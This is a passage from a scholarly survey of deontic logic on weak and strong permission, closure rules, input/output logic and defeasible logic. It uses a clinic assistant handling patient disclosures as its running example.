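The argument depends on its third step, which Navarro calls "Raz's Law". This step treats "the law settles that there is no such reason" as equivalent to "the law does not settle that there is such a reason". Alchourrón and Bulygin's notation distinguishes these statements, because only the second is true when an authority has said nothing.

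Bulygin (2002), in *El silencio del derecho*, replies that Raz has defined gaps so that they are impossible. Under Raz's definition of permission, the closure rule becomes "what is not prohibited is not prohibited". Bulygin remarks that we learn no more about gaps from this than we learn about the weather from "it is not raining if and only if it is not raining". He adds that a conclusive permission may not fully answer a legal question. If the law forbids an act, someone who asks whether the law requires it will learn from Raz's second answer that omitting it is permissible. That is true, but the person needed to know that omitting it is compulsory.

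Raz himself had drawn the distinction his argument needs. Bulygin quotes an earlier book in which Raz says that a normative system does not regulate acts that are permitted only because no norm requires their omission. In the 1979 paper, Raz also recognizes *explicit* permissions, which somebody grants and can cancel reasons in advance. If we define a gap as the absence of both a requirement and an explicit permission, whether a system has gaps depends on its content.

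The dispute matters in practice because Raz thinks his closure rule decides cases. On his view, if someone claims a service that no law gives them a right to, the court should reject the claim. Navarro objects that a tautology cannot impose a duty on a judge, so any duty to dismiss such claims must come from a legal source. Criminal law usually has such a source in *nullum crimen*, but civil law often has none, and in a civil dispute a finding that one party was free to act can leave the other to bear the loss. Navarro quotes the Dutch legal theorist Arend Soeteman, who sees no reason why a civil judge should refuse compensation whenever no law had specifically forbidden the wrong in advance.

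Spector thinks Raz's critics have misunderstood what kind of statement Raz was making. Alchourrón and Bulygin describe a system from outside, by listing which norms belong to it. Raz is concerned with the statements that judges, lawyers and citizens use as premises when they decide what to do. Spector argues that in this reasoning, the absence of a legal reason against an act works like a permission, even though nobody has issued one. He concludes that Bulygin is right about systems seen from outside and Raz is right about reasoning within them.

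This is a fair account of how lawyers talk, but it depends on a premise that Spector states only in passing, that from the legal point of view legal reasons exclude all others. A judge may have to accept that premise, but the manager's assistant does not. The manager's likely wishes are a good reason to ask before accepting an invitation, whether or not any norm mentions them, so the lack of a reason against accepting in the manager's instructions does not by itself give the assistant a reason to accept.

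### Why the two closure rules are not mirror images

Even if an authority has to issue the closure rule, it can't choose freely between the two. Von Wright shows that the prohibitive rule contradicts itself if it is unrestricted. He thinks Aristotle may have had this rule in mind in a passage on suicide in the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

Suppose that a system contains no permission to do a and no permission to forbear from a. An unrestricted rule against whatever is not permitted then has these consequences:

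1. Doing a is not permitted, so the rule forbids it: O(not-a).
2. Forbearing from a is not permitted, so the rule forbids that too: O(a).
3. Anyone who has the ability and the opportunity to do a either does it or forbears, and so disobeys one of the two norms.

A single unmentioned act is enough for the contradiction.

Permissive closure gives the subject both a permission to do a and a permission to forbear, which are compatible. To be sure that the rule is safe we also have to compare the new permissions with the system's existing commands. His definition of compatibility makes this easy, at least for norms without conditions:

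1. Start with a consistent set N, and add P(x) for every act or forbearance x that N does not forbid.
2. Permissions never conflict with one another, so any conflict must be between a new permission and the commands in N.
3. P(x) conflicts with those commands only if nobody could do x without disobeying at least one of them.
4. In that case N already entails a prohibition on x, and the rule would not have permitted x.

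So permissive closure cannot make a consistent set of norms inconsistent. It also does not require the authority to know which acts there are.

Von Wright says that unrestricted prohibitive closure would be consistent if, for every possible result of action, there were already a permission to achieve it or a permission to forbear. He thinks nobody could meet this condition without a complete inventory of acts. But an authority could meet it by issuing a general norm such as "you may forbear from anything you have not been ordered to do". Ryding made the same point about permissive closure.

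Von Wright's own repair is to let the rule apply to acts and not to forbearances, so that any act which is not permitted is forbidden. If the system does not mention a, then doing a is forbidden, and it follows that forbearing is permitted. Applied to the clinic, the three rules give these results:

| | Clinic's norms alone | With permissive closure | With prohibitive closure over acts | With unrestricted prohibitive closure |
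|---|---|---|---|---|
| disclosing an appointment time | permitted | permitted | permitted | obligatory |
| withholding an appointment time | no status | permitted | no status | forbidden |
| disclosing a diagnosis | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| sending the summary of charges | no status | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| not sending the summary | no status | permitted | obligatory | forbidden |

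The last column contains the contradiction, since it forbids the assistant both to send the summary and not to send it. A less obvious fault is that the unrestricted rule turns a permission into a command. The clinic said that the assistant may disclose appointment times but did not say that it may withhold them, so the rule forbids withholding them.

The repaired rule avoids both faults, but it leaves open whether the assistant may decline to disclose an appointment time. It therefore closes the clinic's system for acts but not for forbearances. A general permission to forbear from whatever the clinic has not ordered would fill the remaining gap.

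Von Wright mentions another default rule, which forbids every forbearance that is not permitted but does not apply to acts. Under this rule, the assistant would have to send the summary because nobody has said that it may refrain. A clinic is unlikely to want this, and the rule can also create contradictory obligations. If the clinic has not mentioned the order in which the assistant answers letters, the assistant must answer the insurer before the patient and also the patient before the insurer.

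Closing over acts raises a similar but milder difficulty. A permission to do something does not entail permission to do it in any particular way, so no norm permits the clinic's assistant to disclose appointment times by telephone, by letter or by any other method. If the closure rule forbids every method, the assistant cannot use the permission. The obvious remedy is to read a general permission as covering each way of using it that no other norm forbids, and only then to apply the closure rule. Governatori and Rotolo attach roughly this condition to free choice. An authority that adopts a prohibitive default therefore has more reason than others to settle how far its permissions extend.

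### When a new prohibition arrives

Suppose the clinic has a permissive closure rule, and the assistant has relied on it to send insurers summaries of charges. If the clinic then forbids sending them, the default permission lapses, because the closure rule permits only what the other norms do not forbid. The clinic does not have to withdraw the permission separately, and it has not contradicted itself.

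A specific permission, such as "you may send summaries of charges", has no condition that the new prohibition could make false, so the two norms would conflict until the clinic repealed the permission.

Bulygin uses the same test to distinguish weak from strong permission, since a new prohibition is consistent with a weak permission but conflicts with a strong one. (His formal example contains a slip, since its norm permits the omission of an act and therefore conflicts with a command to do it, not with a prohibition.)

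A default permission is strong by von Wright's definition, because an authority has issued it. Under this test, however, it looks weak, because it gives way to a new prohibition just as a weak permission does. The clinic's assistant would respond to new prohibitions in the same way whether the clinic had a permissive closure rule or had merely said nothing about summaries, so an observer would have to look for the rule itself to tell which was the case.

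| Status of sending the summary | Before the new prohibition | After it |
|---|---|---|
| weakly permitted, with no closure rule | not forbidden, and nobody has permitted it | forbidden |
| permitted by the closure rule | permitted | forbidden |
| permitted by a specific norm | permitted | both permitted and forbidden |

The default permission also gives the assistant little protection against prohibitions from lower authorities. Von Wright reads *nullum crimen* as permitting whatever is not forbidden within the whole order, which includes the norms of lower authorities as well as those of the supreme one. If the clinic lets its head of records issue prohibitions, any one of them ends the default permission for the act it forbids. A specific permission would at least have given the assistant something to cite in reply. The clinic could give the default the same force by adopting a different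 rule, one that permits whatever the clinic itself has not forbidden.

This makes closure rules hard to fit into Monti's proposal to do without permissive norms. A closure rule cannot be a repeal, because it covers only acts that no norm forbids, so there is no prohibition to repeal. It also hardly limits officials' power to issue norms if any prohibition they issue defeats it. *Normas permisivas y clausura de los sistemas normativos* examines the proposal to replace permissive norms with repeals and concludes that closure rules have an important function of their own. Monti's best reply may be to adopt the other reading of *nullum crimen* and treat the rule as an instruction to judges not to punish.

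Prohibitive closure forbids every act that the clinic has not permitted, so sending a summary is forbidden by default. If the clinic later says "you may send summaries", the default prohibition no longer applies and there is no conflict, whereas a specific prohibition on sending summaries would have to be repealed.

### Defaults for delegated authority

In *Norms of Higher Order*, von Wright finds it natural to treat ordinary conduct as permitted unless it is forbidden. For issuing norms to others, he finds the opposite default much more natural: it is forbidden unless it is permitted. A city's magistrates may set speed limits and parking rules because a higher authority has allowed them to, but most people would not infer that they may also impose an income tax just because no law forbids it.

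Neither default follows from the nature of permission. Von Wright considers the view that an authority with limited powers is forbidden to issue any norm outside them. He replies that any such prohibition is "a norm in its own right", which somebody has to issue.

The rule must again apply only to acts, here acts of issuing norms, or it would forbid the magistrates both to regulate something and to leave it unregulated. Von Wright concludes that it must also exempt the sovereign, the authority whose power nobody else has delegated. If the rule said that nobody may issue a norm without express permission, it would forbid the act that created it, because the authority that issued it had no such permission. Granting the permission afterwards would not help, because that is itself issuing a norm and would also need permission. With the exemption, the rule can apply consistently to everyone below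 the sovereign, although he does not say whether it would be altogether reasonable.

Von Wright calls a norm *valid* if a higher norm permits its authority to issue it, and *invalid* if a higher norm forbids this. If no higher norm deals with the matter, the authority issues the norm as a sovereign. Suppose the clinic has authorized its head of records to instruct the assistant about filing, and the head of records orders it to send the insurer the summary. Without a default rule for such cases, the order is neither valid nor invalid, and the head of records technically gives it as a second sovereign alongside the clinic.

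The order is invalid under the prohibitive default. It still exists, in von Wright's view, and the assistant may be under pressure to obey it, but the clinic can treat it as a usurpation of power. If the default were permissive, the order would be valid, and the assistant could trace it back to the clinic's will.

Von Wright's theory supplies a further reason to avoid the permissive default here, though he does not mention it. He counts permissions to issue norms as rights, and the case of the director and her two department heads showed that nobody can consistently grant rights to give conflicting orders. A clinic that let its department heads issue any order it had not forbidden would be granting such rights, because one head could order the assistant to send the summary and another could order it not to.

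The contrast between conduct and authority also suggests why a careful assistant hesitates to accept an invitation in the manager's name. Accepting doesn't issue a norm, so it counts as conduct, for which von Wright finds the permissive default natural. But it obliges the manager to turn up. In that respect it is more like exercising delegated power than like smoking or keeping a bobcat, and many people would expect the assistant to need permission.

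## Permission under conditional norms

The clinic's norms have so far held in all circumstances, but most instructions are conditional. A clinic would normally let its assistant disclose a diagnosis if the patient has consented, and forbid it otherwise. *The Analysis of Norms* calls a norm *hypothetical* if it applies only under some condition beyond the opportunity to act. "Shut the window if it starts raining" is hypothetical, whereas "shut the window" applies whenever the window is open. Under hypothetical norms, one new fact can change an act's status, so we must define weak and strong permission relative to a condition.

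### Rules as pairs

Input/output logic represents a conditional norm as a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what ought to be the case if a holds. The pair is not a sentence, so it is neither true nor false. In *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2003), Makinson and van der Torre say they wanted an approach to conditional norms that does not assume directives have truth-values.

Some logicians, including Alchourrón and Bulygin, had hoped to get a logic of norms from the logical relations between norm-propositions. Stolpe (2010), in *Norm-system revision*, thinks this has the order backwards, because to know whether the clinic's system contains a derived norm, we first have to know which norms follow from the ones the clinic has issued. The objection seems right, but it does not affect the system Åqvist reconstructs, which gives norms their own logic, though it has to treat them as true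 or false to do so.

Let G be a set of pairs that express obligations. In the simplest version of the logic, the operation *out* finds what is obligatory under a condition a in three steps:

1. Take everything that follows logically from a.
2. Collect the x of every rule in G whose condition is among those consequences.
3. Take everything that follows logically from what you have collected.

In symbols, out(G, a) = Cn(G(Cn(a))). If x is in out(G, a), we say that the pair (a, x) is in out(G). Ordinary logic is used only in the first and third steps, to prepare the input and unpack the output. Makinson and van der Torre compare this role to a secretary's.

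One can also generate out(G) with rules of inference. *Strengthening* extends an obligation to any more specific condition, so a duty that holds whenever an insurer asks also holds when an insurer asks on a Monday. A second rule combines two obligations under the same condition into one. A third, *weakening*, derives the logical consequences of an obligation. The three other systems in the original family add reasoning by cases, the chaining of rules, or both.

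### Three kinds of permission

In *Permission from an Input/Output Perspective*, Makinson and van der Torre (2003) distinguish three kinds of permission. Let P now be the set of permissions the authority has explicitly given, each also written as a pair.

- x is *negatively* permitted under a if (a, not-x) is not in out(G).
- x is *statically* permitted under a if (a, x) is in out of G together with at most one member of P.
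- x is *dynamically* permitted under a if adding the prohibition (a, not-x) to G would forbid something that is already statically permitted under some consistent condition.

Negative permission is weak permission relative to a condition. Static permission is strong permission, given expressly or by implication. Every obligatory act is also statically permitted, because the "at most" in the definition makes out(G) alone enough to establish a static permission. Dynamic permission has no counterpart in the earlier definitions.

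Suppose the clinic has the following rules:

- G: if an insurer asks about a patient, log the enquiry.
- G: if the patient has not consented, do not disclose the diagnosis.
- P: if the patient has consented, you may disclose the diagnosis.

An insurer asks for a summary of charges that names no illness, and also asks for the diagnosis.

| Condition | Act | Negative | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
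| an insurer asks | log the enquiry | yes | yes | yes |
| an insurer asks | send the summary | yes | no | no |
| an insurer asks | disclose the diagnosis | yes | no | yes |
| an insurer asks and the patient has consented | disclose the diagnosis | yes | yes | yes |
| an insurer asks and the patient has not consented | disclose the diagnosis | no | no | no |

Sending the summary is only negatively permitted, because no rule forbids it and none permits it. The clinic could later forbid it without changing any permission it has given.

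Disclosing the diagnosis, when we know only that an insurer has asked, is not statically permitted, because the clinic's permission requires consent. It is dynamically permitted for the following reason:

1. Suppose the clinic added the rule "if an insurer asks, do not disclose the diagnosis".
2. By strengthening, this ban would also hold if an insurer asks and the patient has consented.
3. But disclosure is statically permitted in that case, and the case can arise.

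The assistant should not treat this as a licence to disclose, since the patient may not have consented. The result is more useful to whoever writes the rules. It shows the head of records that a general ban on disclosing diagnoses to insurers would take back part of what the clinic has allowed.

In the simplest system, as long as obligations and permissions never conflict, x is dynamically permitted under a exactly when x is statically permitted under some possible condition at least as specific as a. The three steps above prove one direction. To prove the other, suppose that banning x under a would forbid an act z that is permitted under c. G alone does not forbid z under c, so the new ban must apply under c, which means that c is at least as specific as a. The ban on x can forbid z only if, given the obligations in G, doing z involves doing x. The permission to do z under c therefore also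 covers x.

### How an agent can lose a permission

Like weak permission under unconditional norms, negative permission can disappear when the clinic adds obligations to G. It can also disappear when the assistant learns new facts, even if G stays the same. For example, if the assistant knows only that an insurer has asked for the diagnosis, disclosing it is negatively permitted, because the request does not imply that consent is missing. An assistant that entered only this fact, found no prohibition and disclosed the diagnosis might break a rule that was already in G.

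| | More obligations in G | More permissions in P | More facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative permission | can be lost | unchanged | can be lost |
| Static permission | can be gained | can be gained | can be gained |
| Dynamic permission | can be gained | can be gained | can be lost |

A static permission still holds whatever circumstances are added, which is convenient but sometimes gives the wrong result. If a patient has consented to disclosure but a court has since sealed the file, disclosure is still statically permitted, because strengthening extends the permission to the new circumstances. To prevent this, the clinic would have to write the exception into the condition or use a logic in which rules can have exceptions.

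### Why permissions apply one at a time

Static permission lets the assistant combine a permission with any number of obligations but not with another permission. Suppose the clinic says that if an insurer asks for a summary, the assistant may send it and may also decline. If both permissions were added to G together, out would yield both "the assistant sends the summary" and "the assistant does not send the summary". Everything follows from a contradiction, so the assistant would also be permitted to disclose any diagnosis. Added one at a time, the permissions allow it to send the summary or decline, and change nothing else.

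Two permissions may be unsafe to combine even if it is possible to act on both. Olszewski and colleagues give the standard example that Alice may drink and may drive, but may not drink and drive. They trace the practice of considering permissions one at a time to von Wright, who does so in his definition of compatible norms.

The restriction also blocks some harmless combinations. If Alice may drink and may take a taxi, she may presumably do both. Hansen proposes letting permissions combine as long as they remain jointly consistent, an idea Olszewski and colleagues think is worth investigating. This seems to handle the taxi case better. But drinking and driving are also logically consistent, so the proposal blocks that combination only if the rules include a ban on doing both.

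### Comparison with von Wright's test

Dynamic permission resembles von Wright's test for an entailed permission, because both involve adding a prohibition and checking for a conflict. But von Wright requires a conflict whenever the new prohibition applies, whereas dynamic permission requires a conflict in only one possible case. A ban on disclosing diagnoses to insurers conflicts with the clinic's permission only if the patient has consented. Disclosing to insurers is therefore dynamically permitted, but von Wright's test does not yield a permission to do so.

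Static permission is closer to von Wright's notion but slightly stricter. Suppose the clinic gives one permission to send summaries if the patient has consented and another to send them if not. Whichever case arose, a general prohibition on sending summaries would make one of these permissions unusable, so by von Wright's test the clinic has permitted sending them. But when consent is unknown, sending them is not statically permitted, because each permission covers only some cases and the definition allows only one permission to be used at a time. An assistant that relied on static permission would have to find out whether the patient had consented, even though the clinic permits sending the summaries either way.

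### Deriving permissions by rules

Olszewski and colleagues extend negative and static permission, which they call weak and strong, to a family of sixteen systems that includes the original four. Some of the newer systems drop weakening, and some combine obligations only if the result is consistent with the condition. The paper leaves out dynamic permission because the methods Makinson and van der Torre used for it do not work in systems with this consistency check.

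Two examples motivate the newer systems. In a medical case adapted from Fred Feldman, a medicine is safe only in combination with a second one. A doctor may give both, but weakening turns this into a permission to give the first alone. In the other example, people should keep their promises, and someone who has broken a promise may explain why. Without a check, combining these norms permits someone who has broken a promise to keep it and explain why they did not. The check blocks this conclusion because keeping the promise contradicts the condition that it is broken.

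The main results concern whether one can derive permissions step by step, as one derives obligations. Each rule for obligations yields two rules for permissions. The *subverse* rule, for strong permission, replaces one obligation in the premises, and the obligation in the conclusion, with permissions. For example, a permission to disclose and a duty to log yield a permission to disclose and log. The *inverse* rule, for weak permission, reverses the direction of inference. Strengthening carries obligations from general conditions to specific ones, so its inverse carries weak permissions from specific conditions to general ones. For example, if disclosure is not forbidden when an insurer asks and the patient has consented, it is not forbidden given only that an insurer asks.

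Olszewski and colleagues prove that both sets of rules derive only permissions that satisfy the definitions. It is harder to prove that the subverse rules derive every strong permission. That proof depends on the *non-repetition property*, which a system has if every derivable conclusion can be derived using each starting norm only once. No subverse rule takes two permissions as premises, so if a derivation uses the same permission in two branches, each branch ends in a permission and no rule can join them. Non-repetition avoids this problem because the derivation can always be rewritten to use the permission once.

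Seven of the sixteen systems have the property, and for these the subverse rules are complete. Makinson and van der Torre had already proved it for three of the seven, which belong to the original four. Olszewski and colleagues think the property unlikely to hold in two systems that allow reasoning by cases but not weakening, and they give derivations that appear to need a norm twice. In terms of the clinic, one of these derivations could run as follows:

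1. If an insurer asks, the assistant may reply and log the enquiry.
2. If the enquiry is urgent, the assistant must reply and inform the manager.
3. If it is a complaint, the assistant must log it and inform the manager.
4. An insurer sends an enquiry that is either urgent or a complaint, but the assistant cannot tell which.
5. If it is urgent, the first two norms together permit the assistant to reply, log the enquiry and inform the manager.
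6. If it is a complaint, the first and third norms permit the same.

The assistant may therefore do all three things, but the argument uses the first permission twice, once in each case. With weakening, the assistant could first conclude that it must inform the manager in either case, then add the permission only once. Without weakening, it cannot separate the duty to inform the manager from the rest of each rule. This shows only that the subverse rules are not enough, and strong permission in these systems may still have a complete set of rules.

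Olszewski and colleagues prove no completeness result for weak permission in any of the systems. They explain that weak permission comes from the absence of norms, so establishing it requires showing that a prohibition cannot be derived, which is much harder in a system of rules than deriving something. Under a stronger logic, more obligations follow from the same rules, so there are more strong permissions and fewer weak ones.

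### When a system of conditional norms is coherent

Unlike unconditional norms, conditional norms may conflict only in certain circumstances, which may not have arisen yet. Suppose the clinic adds the ban on disclosing diagnoses to insurers and keeps its permission to disclose them with the patient's consent. The two norms do not conflict until an insurer asks about a patient who has consented.

Olszewski and colleagues therefore distinguish several notions of coherence. One can require the norms to agree given the present facts, given some possible addition to the facts, given every possible addition, or given the condition of each norm in turn. The clinic's norms fail only the requirement to agree given every possible addition. They agree given the condition of each norm because no single norm mentions both the insurer and the consent.

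Each requirement also has a stricter version, in which the obligations must be consistent with the facts as well as with one another. Under this version, if an assistant discloses a diagnosis without consent, the system becomes incoherent because the facts contradict the assistant's duty. The stricter version helps work out what someone should do after a violation, but it seems a poor test of the rules themselves, since breaking the clinic's rules did not make them worse.

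Four requirements, each in two versions, give eight notions of coherence. All of them compare permissions with the obligations one at a time. Olszewski and colleagues conclude that the right notion depends on the logic and the application. An authority drafting rules has good reason to require agreement under every possible addition to the facts, because it cannot know which cases will come up. For an agent that knows the facts and has to act now, agreement given those facts is enough.

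In a coherent system, every obligatory act is strongly permitted and every strongly permitted act is weakly permitted. The same is true of a consistent set of unconditional norms.

Von Wright describes a different fault, which none of these notions was designed to find. Someone orders a man to close a window whenever it is open and to open it whenever it is closed. He can obey each order when it applies, so the orders are consistent, but obeying one always brings the other into force. Von Wright calls these "Sisyphos-orders". Two automated rules that keep reversing each other's effects would have the same fault.

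### Permission as derogation

Suppose the head of records adds a blanket ban to G, "never disclose a diagnosis", and nobody withdraws the permission to disclose with consent. Once a patient has consented, the ban and the permission yield a contradiction in the original systems, so every act becomes statically permitted. The effect on dynamic permission is even worse because it isn't limited to cases of consent. Before we add any further prohibition, G already forbids something statically permitted, so every act passes the test for dynamic permission under every condition.

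One precaution is to accept only explicit permissions that G does not already contradict. *Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (2024), which extends the three notions to non-classical logics, includes this restriction in its definition of static permission. The restriction would exclude the blanket ban but not the ban on telling insurers, because G does not forbid disclosure given consent alone, and the conflict appears only when an insurer asks.

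In *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010), Stolpe instead gives explicit permissions priority over obligations. To *derogate* from a norm, in his sense, is to limit its scope by adding exceptions. His example is the Norwegian personal information act, which allows personal information to be processed "only" with the person's consent or on certain other grounds, such as protecting the person's vital interests. The word "only" implies a general prohibition, and the listed permissions suspend it in particular cases.

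Stolpe replaces static and dynamic permission with two notions of his own:

- An act is an *exemption* if the code forbids it, but the prohibition has to go in order to respect an explicit permission.
- An act is *antithetically* permitted if adding a prohibition on it would make the code contradict an explicit permission.

Under the blanket ban, disclosing a consenting patient's diagnosis is an exemption. The prohibition lapses for patients who have consented and remains for those who have not. Suppose instead that the clinic has no blanket ban but requires the assistant to log any disclosure it makes with a patient's consent. Logging is then antithetically permitted, because a rule against logging would in effect forbid the disclosures that the clinic has allowed.

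Stolpe proves that an act is antithetically permitted in a code exactly when it would be an exemption if somebody added a prohibition on it. This makes precise Alchourrón and Bulygin's idea that a permission either cancels an existing prohibition or bars a later one. It also shows what Ross left out when he said that permissions only mark exceptions to obligations. A constitutional right usually overrides no existing prohibition, but if the legislature passed one, the right would create an exception to it.

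Antithetic permission is narrower than dynamic permission because it depends only on whether the new prohibition conflicts with an explicit permission under the same condition. The clinic has said nothing about disclosure when the only condition is that an insurer asks, so such disclosure is not antithetically permitted, although it is dynamically permitted. Antithetic permission therefore avoids the step from specific to general conditions that made dynamic permission misleading for the assistant.

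Deciding how much of the code to remove is difficult. Stolpe's definitions use an operation that removes every norm that might contribute to the conflict, and he grants that it is very strong. Suppose the clinic has both the blanket ban and an unconditional duty to keep a log. The code then also implies that the assistant must either not keep a log or not disclose. Together with the duty, this implied norm restores the ban on disclosure, so the operation removes the duty too whenever a patient has consented. A permission to disclose would thus excuse the assistant from keeping a log. Stolpe says one can overcome such problems while preserving his definitions.

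Olszewski and colleagues suggest a simpler way to let permissions make exceptions. They call something obligatory *with exceptions* if it follows from G and its opposite is not strongly permitted. If parking is forbidden but the rules allow it at weekends, the duty not to park holds on Monday but not on Saturday. Using weak permission in the definition would leave every obligation unchanged, because an act is obligatory exactly when its opposite is not weakly permitted.

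In the original systems, this definition also removes the duty to keep a log. Once a patient has consented, the blanket ban contradicts the permission to disclose, and this contradiction makes it strongly permitted not to keep a log. The simplest system with a consistency check and no weakening avoids this because it does not derive the permission not to keep a log from the contradiction.

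## Permission from failure to prove a prohibition

A program that stores the clinic's rules cannot look up weak permissions, because nobody has issued them. To check whether the assistant may send an insurer a summary of charges, the program tries to derive a prohibition on sending it. If it fails, it concludes that sending the summary is weakly permitted. This inference uses *negation as failure*, which treats a statement as false when the program cannot prove it from the stored facts and rules.

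Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, writes the inference as a rule in a logic program:

perm_w(X) ← not obl(~X)

The arrow means "if", ~X is the opposite of X, and "not" means that the program fails to derive what follows. The rule resembles permissive closure, but the subscript distinguishes its conclusion from perm(X), an explicit permission. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) does not use the subscript. In that paper, if permission is the dual of obligation, failing to prove that something is obligatory means that its opposite is permitted. Like standard deontic logic, such a program could not distinguish a permission that was issued from the absence of a prohibition.

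Negation as failure also depends on what someone has entered into the program, whereas von Wright's definition depends on what the authority has issued. If the head of records announces a ban on sending summaries at a meeting and nobody enters it, sending a summary is forbidden, but the program will still classify it as weakly permitted.

### Having no proof and proving that there is none

A program may fail to find a proof that exists, for example because it stopped searching too early. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) therefore requires more than a failed search before an act counts as permitted. Its logic uses *defeasible rules*, whose conclusions normally follow but can be overridden by other rules. For example, someone who places an order must normally pay, but not if the seller already owes them the same amount.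 When two rules conflict, one may have priority over the other.

Leaving aside some details, one proves O(q) in this logic by showing two things:

1. Some rule for O(q) applies, meaning that its conditions hold.
2. Every rule for the opposite of q either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule for q that does.

An act a is weakly permitted if one can refute O(not-a), the prohibition of a. One *refutes* O(q) by showing that any proof of it must fail, because either no rule for O(q) applies, or some rule for the opposite applies and no applicable rule for q is stronger.

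Circular rules show the difference between having no proof and having a refutation. Suppose the assistant must withhold a summary from insurers if it must withhold it from employers, and must withhold it from employers if it must withhold it from insurers. No other rule mentions summaries. Nobody can prove or refute either duty, because doing so would require first proving or refuting the other. In this logic, sending the summary to an insurer is therefore not weakly permitted. It is weakly permitted under the definition in terms of Cn(N), because the clinic's norms do not imply a prohibition.

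In return, weak permissions are easier to derive than in input/output logic, because a refutation is itself a kind of derivation. Governatori and colleagues give an algorithm that works out what can be proved and refuted from a set of rules in time proportional to the size of the set. This is possible partly because the language is simple, with rules that can contain "not" but not "or".

The logic treats missing facts less cautiously than missing proofs. A rule with a factual condition applies only if the fact is on file. As in input/output logic, a ban on disclosing diagnoses without consent therefore has no effect if the file does not mention consent. The clinic can avoid this by banning disclosure in general and adding a stronger rule that permits it if the patient has consented. The ban then applies even if the file does not mention consent.

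### Three ways to compute a permission

The simplest case is weak permission. Governatori and colleagues imagine a park with two rules: one forbids vehicles to enter, and the other requires entry in an emergency. Neither rule applies to a pedestrian out for a walk. One can therefore refute both the duty to stay out and the duty to enter, so the pedestrian is weakly permitted to do either.

A second kind of permission comes from an explicit permissive rule. Suppose one rule forbids the use of private cars at weekends when air pollution is high, and another permits using a car in an emergency. There is an emergency on a polluted weekend. By the logic's proof conditions, the result depends on which rule is stronger:

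| Stronger rule | Using the car is forbidden | Strongly permitted | Weakly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ban | yes | no | no |
| the permission | no | yes | yes |
| neither | no | no | yes |

In the last row, a rule expressly permits the driver to use the car, but the logic surprisingly yields only a weak permission because neither rule prevails over the other. Under the definitions in terms of Cn(N), using the car would be both strongly permitted and forbidden.

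The third kind uses a *defeater*, a rule that can block a conclusion but cannot prove one. Defeaters make it possible to write an exception without imposing a duty. Suppose a rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign allows them. If the exception is written as a stronger rule requiring a U-turn wherever there is such a sign, every driver who reaches one has to turn round. A defeater for making a U-turn would block the prohibition without creating this duty.

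In the car example, a defeater for using the car in an emergency blocks the ban unless the ban is stronger. By itself, this shows only that using the car is not forbidden, which is weak permission. Governatori and colleagues nevertheless treat defeaters as expressing strong permission, because somebody has stated the exception, and they add a definition that lets a program derive a strong permission from a defeater. Von Wright's two concepts of cancelling a norm differ in much the same way.

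With the added definition, defeaters and permissive rules behave almost alike. The main difference is that a permissive rule can list several permissions in order of preference, each taking effect only if one can refute the earlier ones. Governatori and colleagues apply this ordering to the US Copyright Act, which lets a copyright owner claim statutory damages instead of actual damages. The example seems to fit poorly, since the owner may choose statutory damages even when actual damages are available.

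In this logic, an obligatory act is weakly permitted but need not be strongly permitted, because only permissive rules and defeaters produce strong permissions. For von Wright, a command always entails a permission. The difference matters when a rule has a permission as its condition. Suppose the clinic adds the rule "if the assistant may disclose a file, it must log the disclosure". Neither an order to disclose the file nor the absence of a prohibition would trigger this rule. To cover those cases, the clinic would have to write "if the assistant is not obliged to withhold a file". Governatori and colleagues mention a simple change that would let either kind of permission satisfy such a condition.

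### When two duties conflict

When an ambulance reaches the park in an emergency, one rule requires it to enter because there is an emergency, and the other requires it to stay out because it is a vehicle. If neither rule is stronger, each blocks the duty that the other would impose. Entering and staying out are therefore both weakly permitted in the logic.

Under von Wright's definition, by contrast, neither entering nor staying out is weakly permitted, because the rules forbid both. In defeasible logic, a prohibition excludes weak permission only if it prevails over conflicting rules.

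Further duties can depend on which answer one accepts. Governatori adapts a 2019 case in which the Italian government banned the Sea Watch 3, a ship run by a non-governmental organization, from rescuing migrants in waters near Italy. Maritime law requires ships to help nearby ships in distress. In his example, a ship that is permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear of the area. Suppose the Sea Watch 3 alerts the authorities but stays. It has broken the rule about keeping clear if the conflict between the ban and the duty to assist produces a weak permission not to assist, but not if the conflict produces no permission.

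Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in *Deontic Argumentation*, use four norms to isolate the problem. In terms of the clinic, they could be:

- n1: If an insurer asks for a summary, send it.
- n2: If the patient disputes the bill, do not send a summary.
- n3: If you may send the summary and may also not send it, contact the patient.
- n4: At night, do not contact patients.

Neither n1 nor n2 has priority, but n3 is stronger than n4. One night, an insurer asks for a summary of a disputed bill. If the conflict between n1 and n2 makes both sending the summary and not sending it weakly permitted, n3 applies and the assistant has to wake the patient.

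### Three semantics that yield no permission

Whether the weak permissions follow depends on the *semantics*, which determines what conclusions one may draw from a program or a set of arguments. In these systems, one argument *attacks* another if its conclusion conflicts with the other's conclusion or with a step leading to it. Governatori examines three well-known semantics:

- *Well-founded* semantics makes each statement in a program true, false or undefined, and makes true only what the rules force.
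- *Grounded* semantics accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, then those that the accepted arguments defend, and so on until there are no more to add.
- *Stable* semantics settles every question one way or the other, and if there are several ways to do so, its sceptical version accepts only what they have in common.

He proves that none of them yields a weak permission on either side of an unresolved conflict. Write a for sending the summary. His programs do not allow two contradictory duties to hold together, so he writes the conflict as a pair of rules under which each duty holds if the other fails:

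obl(a) ← not obl(¬a)

obl(¬a) ← not obl(a)

Under well-founded semantics, an attempt to derive the weak permission to send goes as follows:

1. perm_w(a) is true only if obl(¬a) is false.
2. obl(¬a) is false only if obl(a) is true.
3. obl(a) is true only if obl(¬a) is false, which is what we were trying to establish.
4. The rules therefore force neither duty to be true or false. Both stay undefined, and so does perm_w(a).

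The same happens to perm_w(¬a). Stable semantics allows two models, one where the assistant must send the summary and is weakly permitted to, and another where it must not send the summary and is weakly permitted not to. Neither weak permission holds in both models, so the sceptical version accepts neither.

For grounded semantics, Governatori treats every weak permission as an argument available from the start, and any argument for the contrary duty can attack it. The arguments for n1 and n2 attack each other, and each also attacks one of the weak permissions. Grounded semantics starts from arguments that have no attackers. Every argument here is attacked, so it accepts neither the duties nor the weak permissions.

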